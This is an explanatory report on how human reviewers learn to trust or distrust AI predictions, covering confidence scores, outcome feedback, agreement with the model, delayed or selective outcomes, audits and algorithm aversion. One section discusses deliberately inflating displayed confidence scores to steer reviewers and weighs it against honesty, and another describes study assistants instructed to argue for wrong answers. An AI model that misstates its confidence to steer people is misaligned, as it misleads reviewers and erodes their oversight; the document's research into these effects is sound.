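The learning rates *α*ᵦ and *α*𝓌 set how much a single outcome matters, and they depend on whether the AI was correct or wrong.

Take somebody in the overconfident group who starts with *b* = 0.62 and *w* = 0.60, close to the group's averages, and sees a score of 80%. The log-odds of their belief are 0.62 + 0.60 × 1.39 = 1.45, so they think the AI is 81% likely to be correct. It turns out to be wrong, so the difference is 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. In this group, the average learning rates after a wrong prediction were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*. The new values are

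*b* = 0.62 − 0.46 × 0.81 = 0.25

*w* = 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.81 × 1.39 = 0.54.

The next time the AI shows 80%, this person will believe it is 73% likely to be correct. Their estimate for a score of 60% also falls, from 70% to 61%, because most of the change was in their baseline trust.

In this group, by contrast, correct predictions mainly increased *w*. After 50 trials, average *b* had fallen to −1.9 and average *w* had risen to about 2.8. Someone with these values believes that a prediction scored at 60% has a 32% chance of being correct, and one scored at 80% has an 88% chance. In the reversed group, learners ended with an average *w* of −2.15, while non-learners ended near zero. The non-learners had stopped using the scores but had not worked out that higher scores meant a lower chance of being correct.

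The model's predictions matched 75% of people's judgements. It estimates six values for each person from 50 yes-or-no answers, so its estimates for the groups are more reliable than its estimates for any one person.

### How far the learning carries

The scores in this experiment were far more informative than most models' scores. An ideal observer who knew the pattern could have correctly judged, 97% of the time, whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers' settings imply that, in the overconfident pattern, predictions shown with 60% confidence were right about 1% of the time and those shown with 80% confidence were right about 95% of the time. Participants could do very well just by finding a cut-off between those two scores.

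Overconfidence is harder to notice in an ordinary model than it was in the experiment. Suppose predictions with a score of 0.95 are right only 88% of the time. A reviewer would need about 100 outcomes for predictions with that score to detect the difference with 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If three in ten predictions have such scores, the reviewer would need more than 300 cases. Participants in the experiment also saw more errors, about 25 in 50 trials, whereas a model that is right 90% of the time would have made about five.

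Li and Steyvers acknowledge that people may learn less when outcomes arrive late or not at all, as they do for reviewers of defendants. Their participants also had no evidence of their own about whether the AI was right. A reviewer with a case file could use it to see which high scores are misleading, or could pay less attention to the scores because of it. The experiment does not show which effect would be stronger.

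Distrust can also outlast the fault that caused it. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether an AI's answers to 60 questions were right, bet up to 10 cents on each judgement, and learned the outcome each time. After ten questions with informative confidence scores, one group saw five wrong answers with scores of 70% to 100%, then 45 more questions with informative scores.

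This group earned 4.0 cents per question after the bad run, compared with 5.2 cents for people who never had one. Five correct answers with very low scores reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents. In a version that mixed mathematics and trivia, misleading scores on one subject also lowered people's bets on the other.

Learning helped Li and Steyvers' participants because the pattern of scores never changed, whereas Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants learned to distrust scores that soon became informative again. Reviewers who have learned to discount overconfident scores may likewise keep discounting them after the organisation corrects them. The organisation should therefore tell reviewers when it changes the scores and let them practise on closed cases with known outcomes.

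### Altering scores on purpose

If people give a good model too little weight, inflated scores might make them follow it more. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with four yes-or-no tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting income. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was fairly well calibrated. Where *L* is the log-odds of the original score for the recommended answer, the display showed a score with log-odds of

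*αL* + *β*.

For example, if *α* and *β* are both 1, a score of 60% becomes 80% and a score of 90% becomes 96%. Vodrahalli and colleagues used data on how earlier participants had responded to advice to find the values of *α* and *β* that should most improve people's final answers.

They then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the altered scores. Accuracy improved more with altered scores on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did only the painting and city tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with altered scores.

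This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose overconfident AI made people less accurate than a calibrated one did. The results probably differ because Vodrahalli and colleagues' advice was much more accurate than their participants. On the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time and unaided people 64%. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the advice's mistakes, the advice is right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that makes people switch to it more often will help. Li and colleagues' AI was right 70% of the time and unaided people 65%. Under the same assumption, in a yes-or-no task with those figures, the AI would be right in only 56% of disagreements.

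Inflated scores can therefore help one reviewer and harm another. In the previous section's example, 40 cases have a score of 0.65. The model is right in 26 of them, reviewer A in 30 and reviewer B in 22. With *α* and *β* at 1, the display would show 0.83 instead of 0.65. If this persuades both reviewers to follow the model in all 40 cases, B gets 4 more decisions right and A gets 4 fewer.

Nizri and colleagues altered scores for a different reason. According to prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The theory's formula for the weight of a probability *p* is

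*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, the value Nizri and colleagues took from an earlier survey of Americans, a displayed 90% has a weight of about 0.79. The display would therefore have to show about 90% to give a true 79% its proper weight. Nizri and colleagues first corrected the scores with isotonic regression, then applied an approximate version of this adjustment.

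They tested the result on Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. One group of 150 people saw the probability of rain for each of 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the probability of repayment. Everyone learned every outcome. Different groups saw raw scores, corrected scores, adjusted versions of either, or scores unrelated to the outcomes.

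Correcting the scores alone barely changed how closely people's ratings tracked the predictions. In both tasks, ratings tracked the predictions significantly more closely when scores were both corrected and adjusted than when they were raw or only corrected. Reported trust did not differ significantly between any of the displays with genuine outcomes.

Correction may still be useful. The raw scores were off by only 6 to 9 points on average, so correcting them changed little of what people saw, and each group had only 30 or 35 people. The advantage of the adjusted scores is also hard to interpret, because Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed the predictions, not whether they made better decisions. Someone who cancels a wedding party at a 30% chance of rain may have judged the probability correctly but consider a soaked party much worse than an unnecessary cancellation.

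### Honesty towards the reviewer

The case for altering scores is that a score matters only through its effect on the reviewer. If people predictably treat 90% as if it were 79%, an accurate score gives them the wrong impression, which an altered score might correct. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare their method to a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means.

The objection is that the reviewer has reason to read the score as fact. Suppose an organisation knows that predictions shown with 90% confidence are right 79% of the time. A reviewer who writes in a defendant's file that the model was 90% confident then unknowingly passes on a falsehood. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and say that their methods are not yet ready for practical use. Li and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could use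 the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them.

Altered scores will probably also stop working if reviewers learn outcomes. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers, but Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount overconfident scores within 50 trials. Reviewers who did the same would cancel out the alteration, and those who discovered that it was deliberate might stop believing other figures. If the model's accuracy later declined, inflated scores would make the decline harder to notice.

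Inflated scores may also affect judgements that reviewers make without the model. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there after they stopped working with the AI. This made most people's self-confidence a poorer guide to their own accuracy.

Practising with a model whose confidence scores are too low can improve people's own calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then worked without it. Those who practised with the AI's original scores, which understated its accuracy, became better calibrated, mainly by giving fewer extreme estimates. Those who saw corrected scores did not become better calibrated, and all the groups improved about equally in accuracy.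 Scores that are too low may therefore be useful in training, where the organisation can explain why they are low. The experiment did not test whether they improve decisions made with the model.

A model can tailor its scores to reviewers without misstating how often its predictions are right. Suppose predictions with a score of 0.7 are right 60% of the time when the reviewer feels sure of their own answer and 80% when the reviewer feels unsure. If both situations are equally common, the score is accurate on average but wrong in each of them. The model could instead show 0.6 when the reviewer feels sure and 0.8 when the reviewer feels unsure, and both scores would be accurate.

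Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this kind of adjustment with an online card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. With about 100 people per group, those given tailored scores chose the likelier colour about 2 percentage points more often, but the evidence was strong only for rounds in which their first guess was already the likelier colour. To use this method, an organisation would have to record each reviewer's own confidence before showing the score. The study also used data from 302 other participants to make the adjustment.

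Another honest option is to leave out the confidence score. Kovach and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Hoong and Dreyfuss that a coarse recommendation is best for people who update their beliefs badly. But reviewer A uses the score to override the model in the right cases, and couldn't do so without it.

If an organisation wants reviewers like B to follow the model more often, it can tell them when the model is more accurate than reviewers are on their own. Next to a prediction with a score of 0.65, the screen might show this message: "In cases like this, the model was right for 13 of every 20 people, and reviewers working alone were right for 11."

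## Giving reviewers the outcomes of past cases

Reviewers can also learn how good a model is from the outcomes of their own past cases. In experiments, people who learned outcomes relied more on good advisers and less on bad ones. Without outcomes, people often judged an adviser by how much it agreed with them. But learning outcomes mostly changed how often people followed an adviser overall, and in one experiment, people who learned that an adviser had a good record rejected fewer of its errors.

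### What each form of feedback can tell a reviewer

Reviewers can receive feedback after each case or as a summary, either immediately or after a delay. If it is delayed, they may have decided hundreds of other cases by then and no longer remember the ones it covers.

Feedback can also cover the model, the reviewer or both. In the earlier table, the reviewer's first answers were right in 68 of 100 cases and the model's predictions were right in 80. After seeing the predictions, the reviewer made 76 correct decisions. If a summary gives only the model's 80%, a reviewer who believes their own judgement is right 85% of the time has no reason to follow the model more often. A summary of only the reviewer's 76% doesn't show that following every prediction would have been better.

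The most useful figures concern the 40 cases where the reviewer initially disagreed with the model. The model was right in 26 of them. The reviewer kept their own answer in 20 and was right in only 8 of those, which suggests they overrode the model too often. Yin and colleagues' summary screen showed the reviewer's accuracy and the model's, but did not show the disagreements separately.

### Outcomes compared with explanations

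Ahn and colleagues compared outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments, one with 800 Mechanical Turk workers and one with 711 people on Prolific. Participants estimated the percentage chance that a couple who had met through speed dating would want a second date. They judged 12 couples alone, then went through the same couples again with a model's estimate for each and could revise their own. The first two couples were for practice. The model was right about 79% of the time on test data, and its estimates were on average more accurate than people's first estimates.

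One group of participants saw no explanation of the model's estimates. A second saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the estimates in general, and a third saw a chart of the facts that most influenced the estimate for each couple. Within each group, some people also learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had effects of 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Combining feedback and explanations had no detectable extra effect.

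The gains in accuracy were smaller. Feedback reduced error by about 0.16 standard deviations among the Mechanical Turk workers and about 0.05 among the Prolific participants, and the second result could easily be due to chance. Explanations made no detectable difference to error in either experiment.

Feedback made people's responses to the advice more extreme. Ahn and colleagues think this is why greater reliance brought so little improvement. Some people overshot the advice. For example, someone who started at 50% and saw a model's estimate of 70% might answer 90%, a weight of advice of 2. Others contradicted the advice by moving away from it. Overshooting rose from 8% of estimates without feedback to 21% with it, and contradicting rose from 3% to 7%.

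Contradicting the model made estimates worse on average, but moderate overshooting did not. In the researchers' analysis, people's improvement over their first estimates kept growing until the weight of advice reached about 2. This may be partly because the researchers measured error as the distance between the estimate and an outcome of either 0% or 100%. Exaggerated estimates can score better on this measure. If the true chance of a second date is 70%, an estimate of 70% has an average error of 42 points, but an estimate of 100% has an average error of only 30.

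When following the model had made their estimate worse, people who received feedback also gave it less weight on the next couple and made larger errors. For example, someone might first say 30%, see the model's estimate of 70%, move to 60%, and then learn that the couple did not go on a second date. Following the model doubled this person's error. A single failure is a poor reason to rely less on the model, because a model that is right 79% of the time will be wrong for about one couple in five.

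This part of the analysis was exploratory, and people chose how far to follow each estimate. Error also rose after harmful advice among people who received no feedback, though this rise was weaker and borderline. These people could not have known that the advice had hurt them, so some of the rise must have another cause, such as several difficult couples in a row. Reliance dropped only among people who learned outcomes.

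### Good and bad chat assistants

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell advisers apart when they differed as much as possible. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a chat assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The assistant ran on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

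On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the correct answer and an unhelpful one always argued for a wrong answer. Both kinds agreed with the student's initial answer on two questions and disagreed on the other two. The fifth question tested what the student had learned about the assistant.

The third experiment had 420 students. Each student's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each question. Some students received a one-line hint, which stated an answer without reasons, instead of the conversation. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

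| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, students followed the unhelpful assistant 48% of the time and the helpful one 38% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With feedback, they followed the helpful assistant about three times as often as the unhelpful one.

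All the advice on the fifth question was wrong, however, so every figure in the table is a rate of over-reliance. Feedback reduced over-reliance on the unhelpful assistant from 48% to 21%, but over-reliance on the helpful one was 67% with feedback and 38% without. Students who received feedback had seen the helpful assistant be right four times, so it was reasonable for them to defer to it. Feedback helped students tell a good assistant from a bad one, but it didn't help them notice when a good assistant was wrong.

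In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about, and the assistant argued against the student's answer whether or not it was correct. Among 123 students who received feedback, 95% accepted the answer from the helpful assistant and 61% accepted the answer from the unhelpful one. Among 128 students without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. People who have just seen an assistant fail four times in a row may therefore still follow it if they have no firm view of their own.

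Students without feedback noticed some errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its correct answers but only 48% of its wrong ones. Yet they did not rely less on the unhelpful assistant afterwards. In the second experiment, students rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed it just as often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who reject an answer need confirmation that they were right before they change how they treat the adviser.

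### How a conversation differs from a prediction

A one-line hint is closer to a model's yes-or-no prediction than a conversation is. Across the third experiment, students accepted the wrong answer to the fifth question 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint. Conversations contain reasons, which can persuade people of a wrong answer but can also be checked. Without feedback, correct answers were more persuasive than wrong ones in the first four conversations, but not in the first four hints (25% for correct answers against 32% for wrong ones). Reviewers who see only a prediction have no argument to test, so they have fewer ways to catch an error without knowing the outcome.

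An adviser's record affected how much people relied on hints as well as on conversations. Reviewers would therefore probably respond to a model's record too, but we can infer little from the percentages in the table about how often they would follow its predictions.

People can learn more about how reliable a source is from a numerical estimate than from a yes or no. Jones and colleagues mention an older experiment in which people estimated the dates of historical events and received someone else's estimates as advice. If an adviser dates the US constitution to 1450, people can tell that the adviser knows little about the subject without being told the correct date. A very implausible estimate of a defendant's risk might also make a reviewer doubt its source, but only if the reviewer has some idea of the right answer.

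Real models also differ from one another much less than these assistants did. Four outcomes are enough to distinguish an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong, but four correct predictions are very weak evidence about whether a model is right 80% or 70% of the time. The 80% model would get all four right 41% of the time, and the 70% model would 24% of the time.

How much people rely on an adviser before any feedback can also vary. In a fourth experiment, 263 people on Prolific received advice either from another participant or from an assistant that ran on the newer GPT-5. On the first question, before the adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with the advice adopted it 83% of the time when it came from the assistant and 50% when it came from a person. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting assistants and lose that trust when they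 see errors. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people gave a good model too little weight at first, so feedback could increase their reliance.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Reviewers who never learn outcomes still see how often the model agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) explain when this is informative. If a reviewer is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, a model is right in a share *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree in a share of cases equal to

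*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A reviewer who is right 70% of the time will agree with a model that is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases, and with one that is right 60% of the time in 54%. The reviewer agrees more often with the better model, but a 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in agreement. The reviewer would need nearly 600 cases with each model to detect that gap reliably, compared with about 80 if they knew the outcomes. A reviewer who is right only half the time would agree equally often with every model, whatever its accuracy.

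Agreement with a model is a better indicator of its accuracy in cases where the reviewer is justifiably confident. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time in those cases, they will agree with the 80% accurate model in 74% of them and with the 60% accurate model in 58%.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn from agreement. Their 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and said which contained more. They then heard a recorded voice give an adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each volunteer was right about 70% of the time. The advisers were right 60% or 80% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the volunteer's.

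Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and half received no feedback on individual answers. Both groups changed their answers and confidence more in response to the more accurate advisers. However, the volunteers heard from each adviser about 100 times, and their own confidence on the task was a fairly good guide to whether they were right.

How often a model agrees with people can also lead them to treat equally accurate models differently. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, by Lu and Yin (2021), reports three experiments on the speed-dating task with Mechanical Turk workers. In the first, 301 people began with 20 profiles on which earlier participants had confidently given mostly the same answer, though it was sometimes wrong. Three models each got 14 of the 20 right, but one gave the popular answer in 40% of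 cases, another in 70% and the third in 100%.

Participants learned no outcomes. They then judged ten harder profiles, for which all three models made the same predictions. People whose model had agreed with them the most switched to its predictions more often than people whose model had agreed with them the least (Cohen's *d* = 0.49). They tended to follow it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so agreement raised average trust.

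In the second experiment, 466 people also saw a summary after the first 20 profiles, which gave the model's accuracy as 50% or 80%. They switched to the model's prediction more often when its accuracy had been 80%, and how much it had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. In the 80% group, people who had agreed with the model more seemed to follow it slightly less, although that difference could be chance.

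Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with a model, and then learned that it was accurate, concluded that their own judgement was poor. The summary gave the model's accuracy but not the participant's, so participants had to guess their own. An organisation could give reviewers both figures.

The third experiment, which had 402 participants and gave them no feedback, tested whether people's confidence when they agree or disagree with a model affects how much they rely on it. Disagreements on cases where people felt confident reduced their reliance, but only if they had also felt confident about the cases where they agreed with the model. If they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure about, confident disagreements made no detectable difference. People who are unsure about most cases may therefore ignore the warning when a model disagrees with them on the few they understand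 well.

This last result is less certain than the other two. The four groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed on at most 8 of the first 12 cases. The remaining groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would otherwise have balanced.

### How shared errors make a poor model look reliable

Reviewers can't reliably judge a model by how often it agrees with them if they make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 defendants, is right about 70 of them, and gets the other 30 wrong by giving too much weight to the seriousness of the current charge. Model P does the same, while model Q relies more on the defendant's age and earlier record.

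| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reviewer both right | 55 | 55 |
| Model and reviewer both wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 25 |
| Only the reviewer right | 15 | 15 |
| Agreement with the reviewer | 80% | 60% |
| Model's accuracy | 60% | 80% |

A reviewer who does not know the outcomes will probably prefer P, because P agrees with the reviewer in 80 cases. But following P every time would lower the reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 60%, while following Q would raise it to 80%. When the reviewer and P agree, they are right in 55 of 80 cases, or 69%, which is about the same as the reviewer alone, so P's agreement is no reason to be more confident in a particular case.

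The proportions in this table come from two of the four advisers in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment. The four advisers covered every combination of 60% or 80% accuracy and 60% or 80% agreement with the participant. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, but when advisers were equally accurate, participants still put more trust in those that agreed with them more often.

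People's behavior was less clear-cut than their reports. Even without feedback, the accurate advisers influenced them somewhat more. People may have felt less sure in the cases they got wrong, and so given less weight to agreement in those cases. This partial protection depends on having some sense of when one is wrong, which a reviewer with a firmly held but mistaken assumption would lack.

In a third experiment, all the advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with the participant about equally often. One adviser agreed more often when the participant was correct and confident, as an adviser with the same biases might. Another agreed more often when the participant was correct but unsure, which is more useful because confident people gain little from confirmation. A third adviser showed neither pattern.

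Among the 23 people without feedback, the adviser that confirmed confident answers was more trusted and more influential than the one with neither pattern. The 25 people with feedback trusted it least. Outcomes therefore helped people recognise which adviser was useful, even though all the advisers were equally accurate. The advisers were recorded voices in a dot-counting task, but the result suggests that the organisation should check whether any model that reviewers find convincing is also accurate in the cases where reviewers are usually wrong.

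### Outcomes that arrive late

Lu and Yin describe delayed outcomes as a common obstacle to learning, as do Jones and colleagues, but neither team tested the effect of delay. Bad outcomes often become known before good ones, so early feedback can mislead reviewers by overstating how often cases end badly.

In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, the model predicts that 250 people will reoffend, and 150 of them do. Of the 750 it predicts will not reoffend, 600 don't. If someone reoffends after three months, the outcome is known at once, but confirming that someone did not reoffend takes the full two years.

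Suppose a third of the reoffenders in each group reoffend within six months. A reviewer who learns each outcome as soon as it is known will by then have learned 100 outcomes, all of them reoffenses. The model predicted 50 of these correctly, so its observed accuracy is 50%, although its true accuracy is 75%. In these cases, every prediction of reoffending was correct and every prediction of no reoffending was wrong. A reviewer who judged the model by these cases alone would trust its predictions of reoffending, which are right only 60% of the time, and distrust its predictions of no reoffending, which are right 80% of the time.

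An organisation can avoid this bias by waiting until the full period has passed for a group of cases, then reporting all their outcomes together. Since reviewers will have forgotten most of these cases, it should show them the file, the prediction and their own first answer again. It should also say whether the model has changed since then, because reviewers may otherwise learn to correct mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

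### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Waiting does not help if the decision determines whether an outcome ever becomes known. For example, a reviewer of 1,000 loan applications might follow every prediction of repayment and override predictions of default only for 60 applicants who look unusually safe. The lender then gives loans to the applicants it expects to repay, so it never learns whether the others would have repaid.

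| | Applicants | Would repay | Does the lender learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts repayment, reviewer follows | 700 | 630 | Yes |
| Model predicts default, reviewer overrides | 60 | 45 | Yes |
| Model predicts default, reviewer follows | 240 | 105 | No |

The model is right about 780 of the 1,000 applicants, or 78%. Among the 760 who receive loans, it is right about 645, so it looks 85% accurate. However, its predictions of default look much worse than they are, because only 15 of the 60 that the reviewer overrode are correct, compared with half of all its predictions of default.

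The reviewer might conclude that the model is usually wrong when it predicts default, and start to override many more of those predictions. But the reviewer had already picked out the safest applicants. Of the remaining 240, 135 (56%) would default. The other 105 would have repaid, but because they were refused loans, the records never show those predictions as errors. A reviewer who followed every prediction of default would never see evidence that some were wrong.

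Decisions can also change the outcome. If a hospital treats a patient because a model predicts that their condition will worsen, the treatment may prevent the decline. A correct warning will then look like a false alarm in the records. Jones and colleagues make a related point about advice on job applications and business decisions, where so many other things affect the result that a failure may be weak evidence about the adviser.

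### Auditing a random sample

An organisation can correct for missing outcomes by picking cases at random, including those in which the reviewer followed the model, and finding out the true outcome of each. A hospital could order a second test for a random sample of patients whose X-rays the model and the reviewer both considered normal. A lender could grant small loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

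In the loan example, auditing 1 in 10 of the 240 refused applicants would reveal 24 outcomes, each of which represents ten people when calculating accuracy. With so few cases, the estimated share who would repay could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Getting within 10 points takes about 95 audited applicants.

A court cannot audit a model by releasing people it considers dangerous just to learn whether the model was right about them. It may be able to use past cases from a period when more such people were released, but conditions may have changed since then. If it cannot use such cases, reviewers should know that the reported accuracy leaves out people who stayed in prison.

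### How many cases a useful summary needs

Showing reviewers a summary of many outcomes is probably safer than alerting them after each one, because participants in a 2024 study by Ahn and colleagues reacted too strongly to single cases in which the model had hurt them. This is an inference, since the study did not test summaries, and it rests on a short speed-dating task with online workers. Reviewers could also look through the individual files after reading the summary to see which predictions failed.

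Splitting the summary by type of case leaves fewer outcomes in each group. The table shows how many cases an organisation needs to detect a difference, calculated with the earlier formula for comparing two proportions and the same settings.

| Model's accuracy in two types of case | Cases needed of each type |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 85% and 75% | about 250 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,100 |

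If one type makes up a tenth of all cases, collecting 250 of them means waiting for about 2,500 outcomes. Pooling outcomes across reviewers shortens the wait, but the organisation should still choose only a few types to compare, before it looks at the results. With 20 separate comparisons and no real differences, it would still have about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference.

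Comparing a reviewer's accuracy with the model's also takes many cases. In the 100-case example, the model was right in 26 of the 40 disagreements and the reviewer in 14. If both were equally likely to be right, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. If the model's true rate is 65%, it takes about 85 disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model is right more often than the reviewer when they disagree. This reviewer disagrees with the model in 40% of cases, so collecting 85 disagreements would take more than 200 cases with known outcomes.

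Until there are enough cases, the summary should give counts, not just percentages. Reviewers who read "The model was right for 7 of 10 people under 21" can at least see how little evidence there is. The 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 40% to 89%, so the model could be worse than a coin toss for these people or better than it is for everyone else.

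## Preparing reviewers for the model's visible errors

Reviewers who learn outcomes will see the model make mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer has a 41% chance of seeing at least one error in the first five cases and an 88% chance in the first 20. After seeing errors, some people stop using a model even though it performs better than they do, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion. Several remedies make people more willing to use a model they know is imperfect, but there is little evidence that these remedies help people catch its wrong predictions.

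### What people do after seeing a model err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a person. In three, participants in a university laboratory used application data to predict how MBA students would rank among their classmates. In the other two, Mechanical Turk workers ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was more accurate than people in all five. Its predictions of the students' ranks were off by about 22 percentiles, compared with 27 to 29 for human predictions, and its rankings of the states were off by about 4 places, compared with 8 or 9.

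The largest experiment used the airline task with 1,036 participants. First, some people made ten forecasts and learned the results, some saw ten of the model's forecasts with the results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each person then chose whether their own forecast or the model's would determine their bonus for one more state. The bonus was $1 for an exact forecast, minus 15 cents for each place the forecast was off.

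The table shows what people chose and what they expected of the model. The choices come from *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data.

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Chose the model | Expected average error, model | Expected average error, self | Exact forecasts expected from the model, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 (54%) | 5.1 | 8.1 | 30 |
| Own | 157 of 261 (60%) | 4.9 | 8.7 | 25 |
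| Model's | 111 of 253 (44%) | 5.8 | 7.3 | 15 |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) | 6.5 | 8.3 | 16 |
| Actual performance | | 4.3 | 8.3 | 6 |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing the results of their own forecasts made no detectable difference to people's choices. Rejecting the model lost people money, since its forecasts would have earned an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for their own.

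Most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human forecaster. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. The same thing happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecast, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues as another case of people turning to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err.

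These participants made a single choice before they saw the case, so the experiments measured average trust. The experiments cannot show whether people would have picked the right forecasts to reject if they had considered each one separately.

### When losing confidence is reasonable

It is sensible for a reviewer to lose some confidence in a model after it makes an error, and how much depends on what the reviewer already knew about it. Suppose a reviewer believes that two models are each 90% accurate. The first was right in 450 of 500 test cases similar to the reviewer's own. Nobody has tested the second, and the reviewer's belief about it is only as firm as if they had seen it get 9 of 10 cases right.

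If prior knowledge is worth *n* cases, of which *h* were correct, and the reviewer then sees *m* new cases, of which *k* are correct, a standard estimate of the model's accuracy is

(*h* + *k*) ÷ (*n* + *m*).

After one error, the estimated accuracy of the tested model falls from 90% to 89.8% (450 ÷ 501), and that of the untested model falls to 81.8% (9 ÷ 11). A reviewer who is right 70% of the time and has no other way to spot errors should still follow either model. Three errors in a row would lower the estimate for the untested model to 69%, and the reviewer should then stop following it. The estimate for the tested model would fall below 70% only after 143 errors in a row, although the reviewer should suspect long before then that something had changed since the test.

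By the same formula, an error should often change the reviewer's estimate more than a correct prediction does. For the untested model, a correct prediction raises the estimate by 0.9 percentage points and an error lowers it by 8.2, nine times as much, because the reviewer expected the model to be right nine times as often as wrong. For a model that the reviewer believes to be right with probability *p*, the ratio is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). An experiment therefore shows aversion only if the reaction to an error is larger than the reaction to a correct prediction by more than this ratio.

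Early errors also move the estimate more when they occur, but the order of errors should not affect the final estimate. If the untested model gets 18 of its first 20 cases right, the estimate ends at 90% whichever two it gets wrong. The estimate drops to 75% and then recovers if the errors come first, or climbs to 96% and then falls back if they come last. The danger is that a reviewer gives up on the model at 75% and ignores the next 18 cases.

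An experimenter could test whether early errors have an excessive effect by showing everyone the same 20 cases, with the errors placed early for some people and late for others, then comparing how the two groups treat the same later predictions. Late errors deserve extra weight only if the model or the cases may have changed. First impressions can last, as they did for participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study after an early run of misleading confidence scores.

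Dietvorst and colleagues' airline experiment shows signs of both reasonable updating and aversion. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of 50 states exactly, but it managed 6. People who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was still far too high but closer to the truth. However, people who had seen both sets of forecasts put the model's average error at 6.5 places, further from the true 4.3 than the estimate by people who had seen none.

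They also still expected the model to make smaller errors than they would, yet most of them bet on themselves. Among people who expected the model's forecasts to be more accurate than their own, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The researchers asked about these expectations after people had chosen, so the answers are imperfect evidence of what people believed when they made the choice. Someone who had just rejected the model may have described it as worse to justify that decision.

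Seeing both the model's and people's forecasts seems to have put participants off the model more when its advantage was smaller. Judging by the published test statistics, the effect was considerably stronger in the first MBA experiment than in the airline one. In the MBA experiment, the bonus depended on getting within 5 percentiles of the right answer, which the model did about 18% of the time and people about 14%. Over 15 practice forecasts, that difference averages less than one success, so some participants may have seen too little evidence that the model was better.

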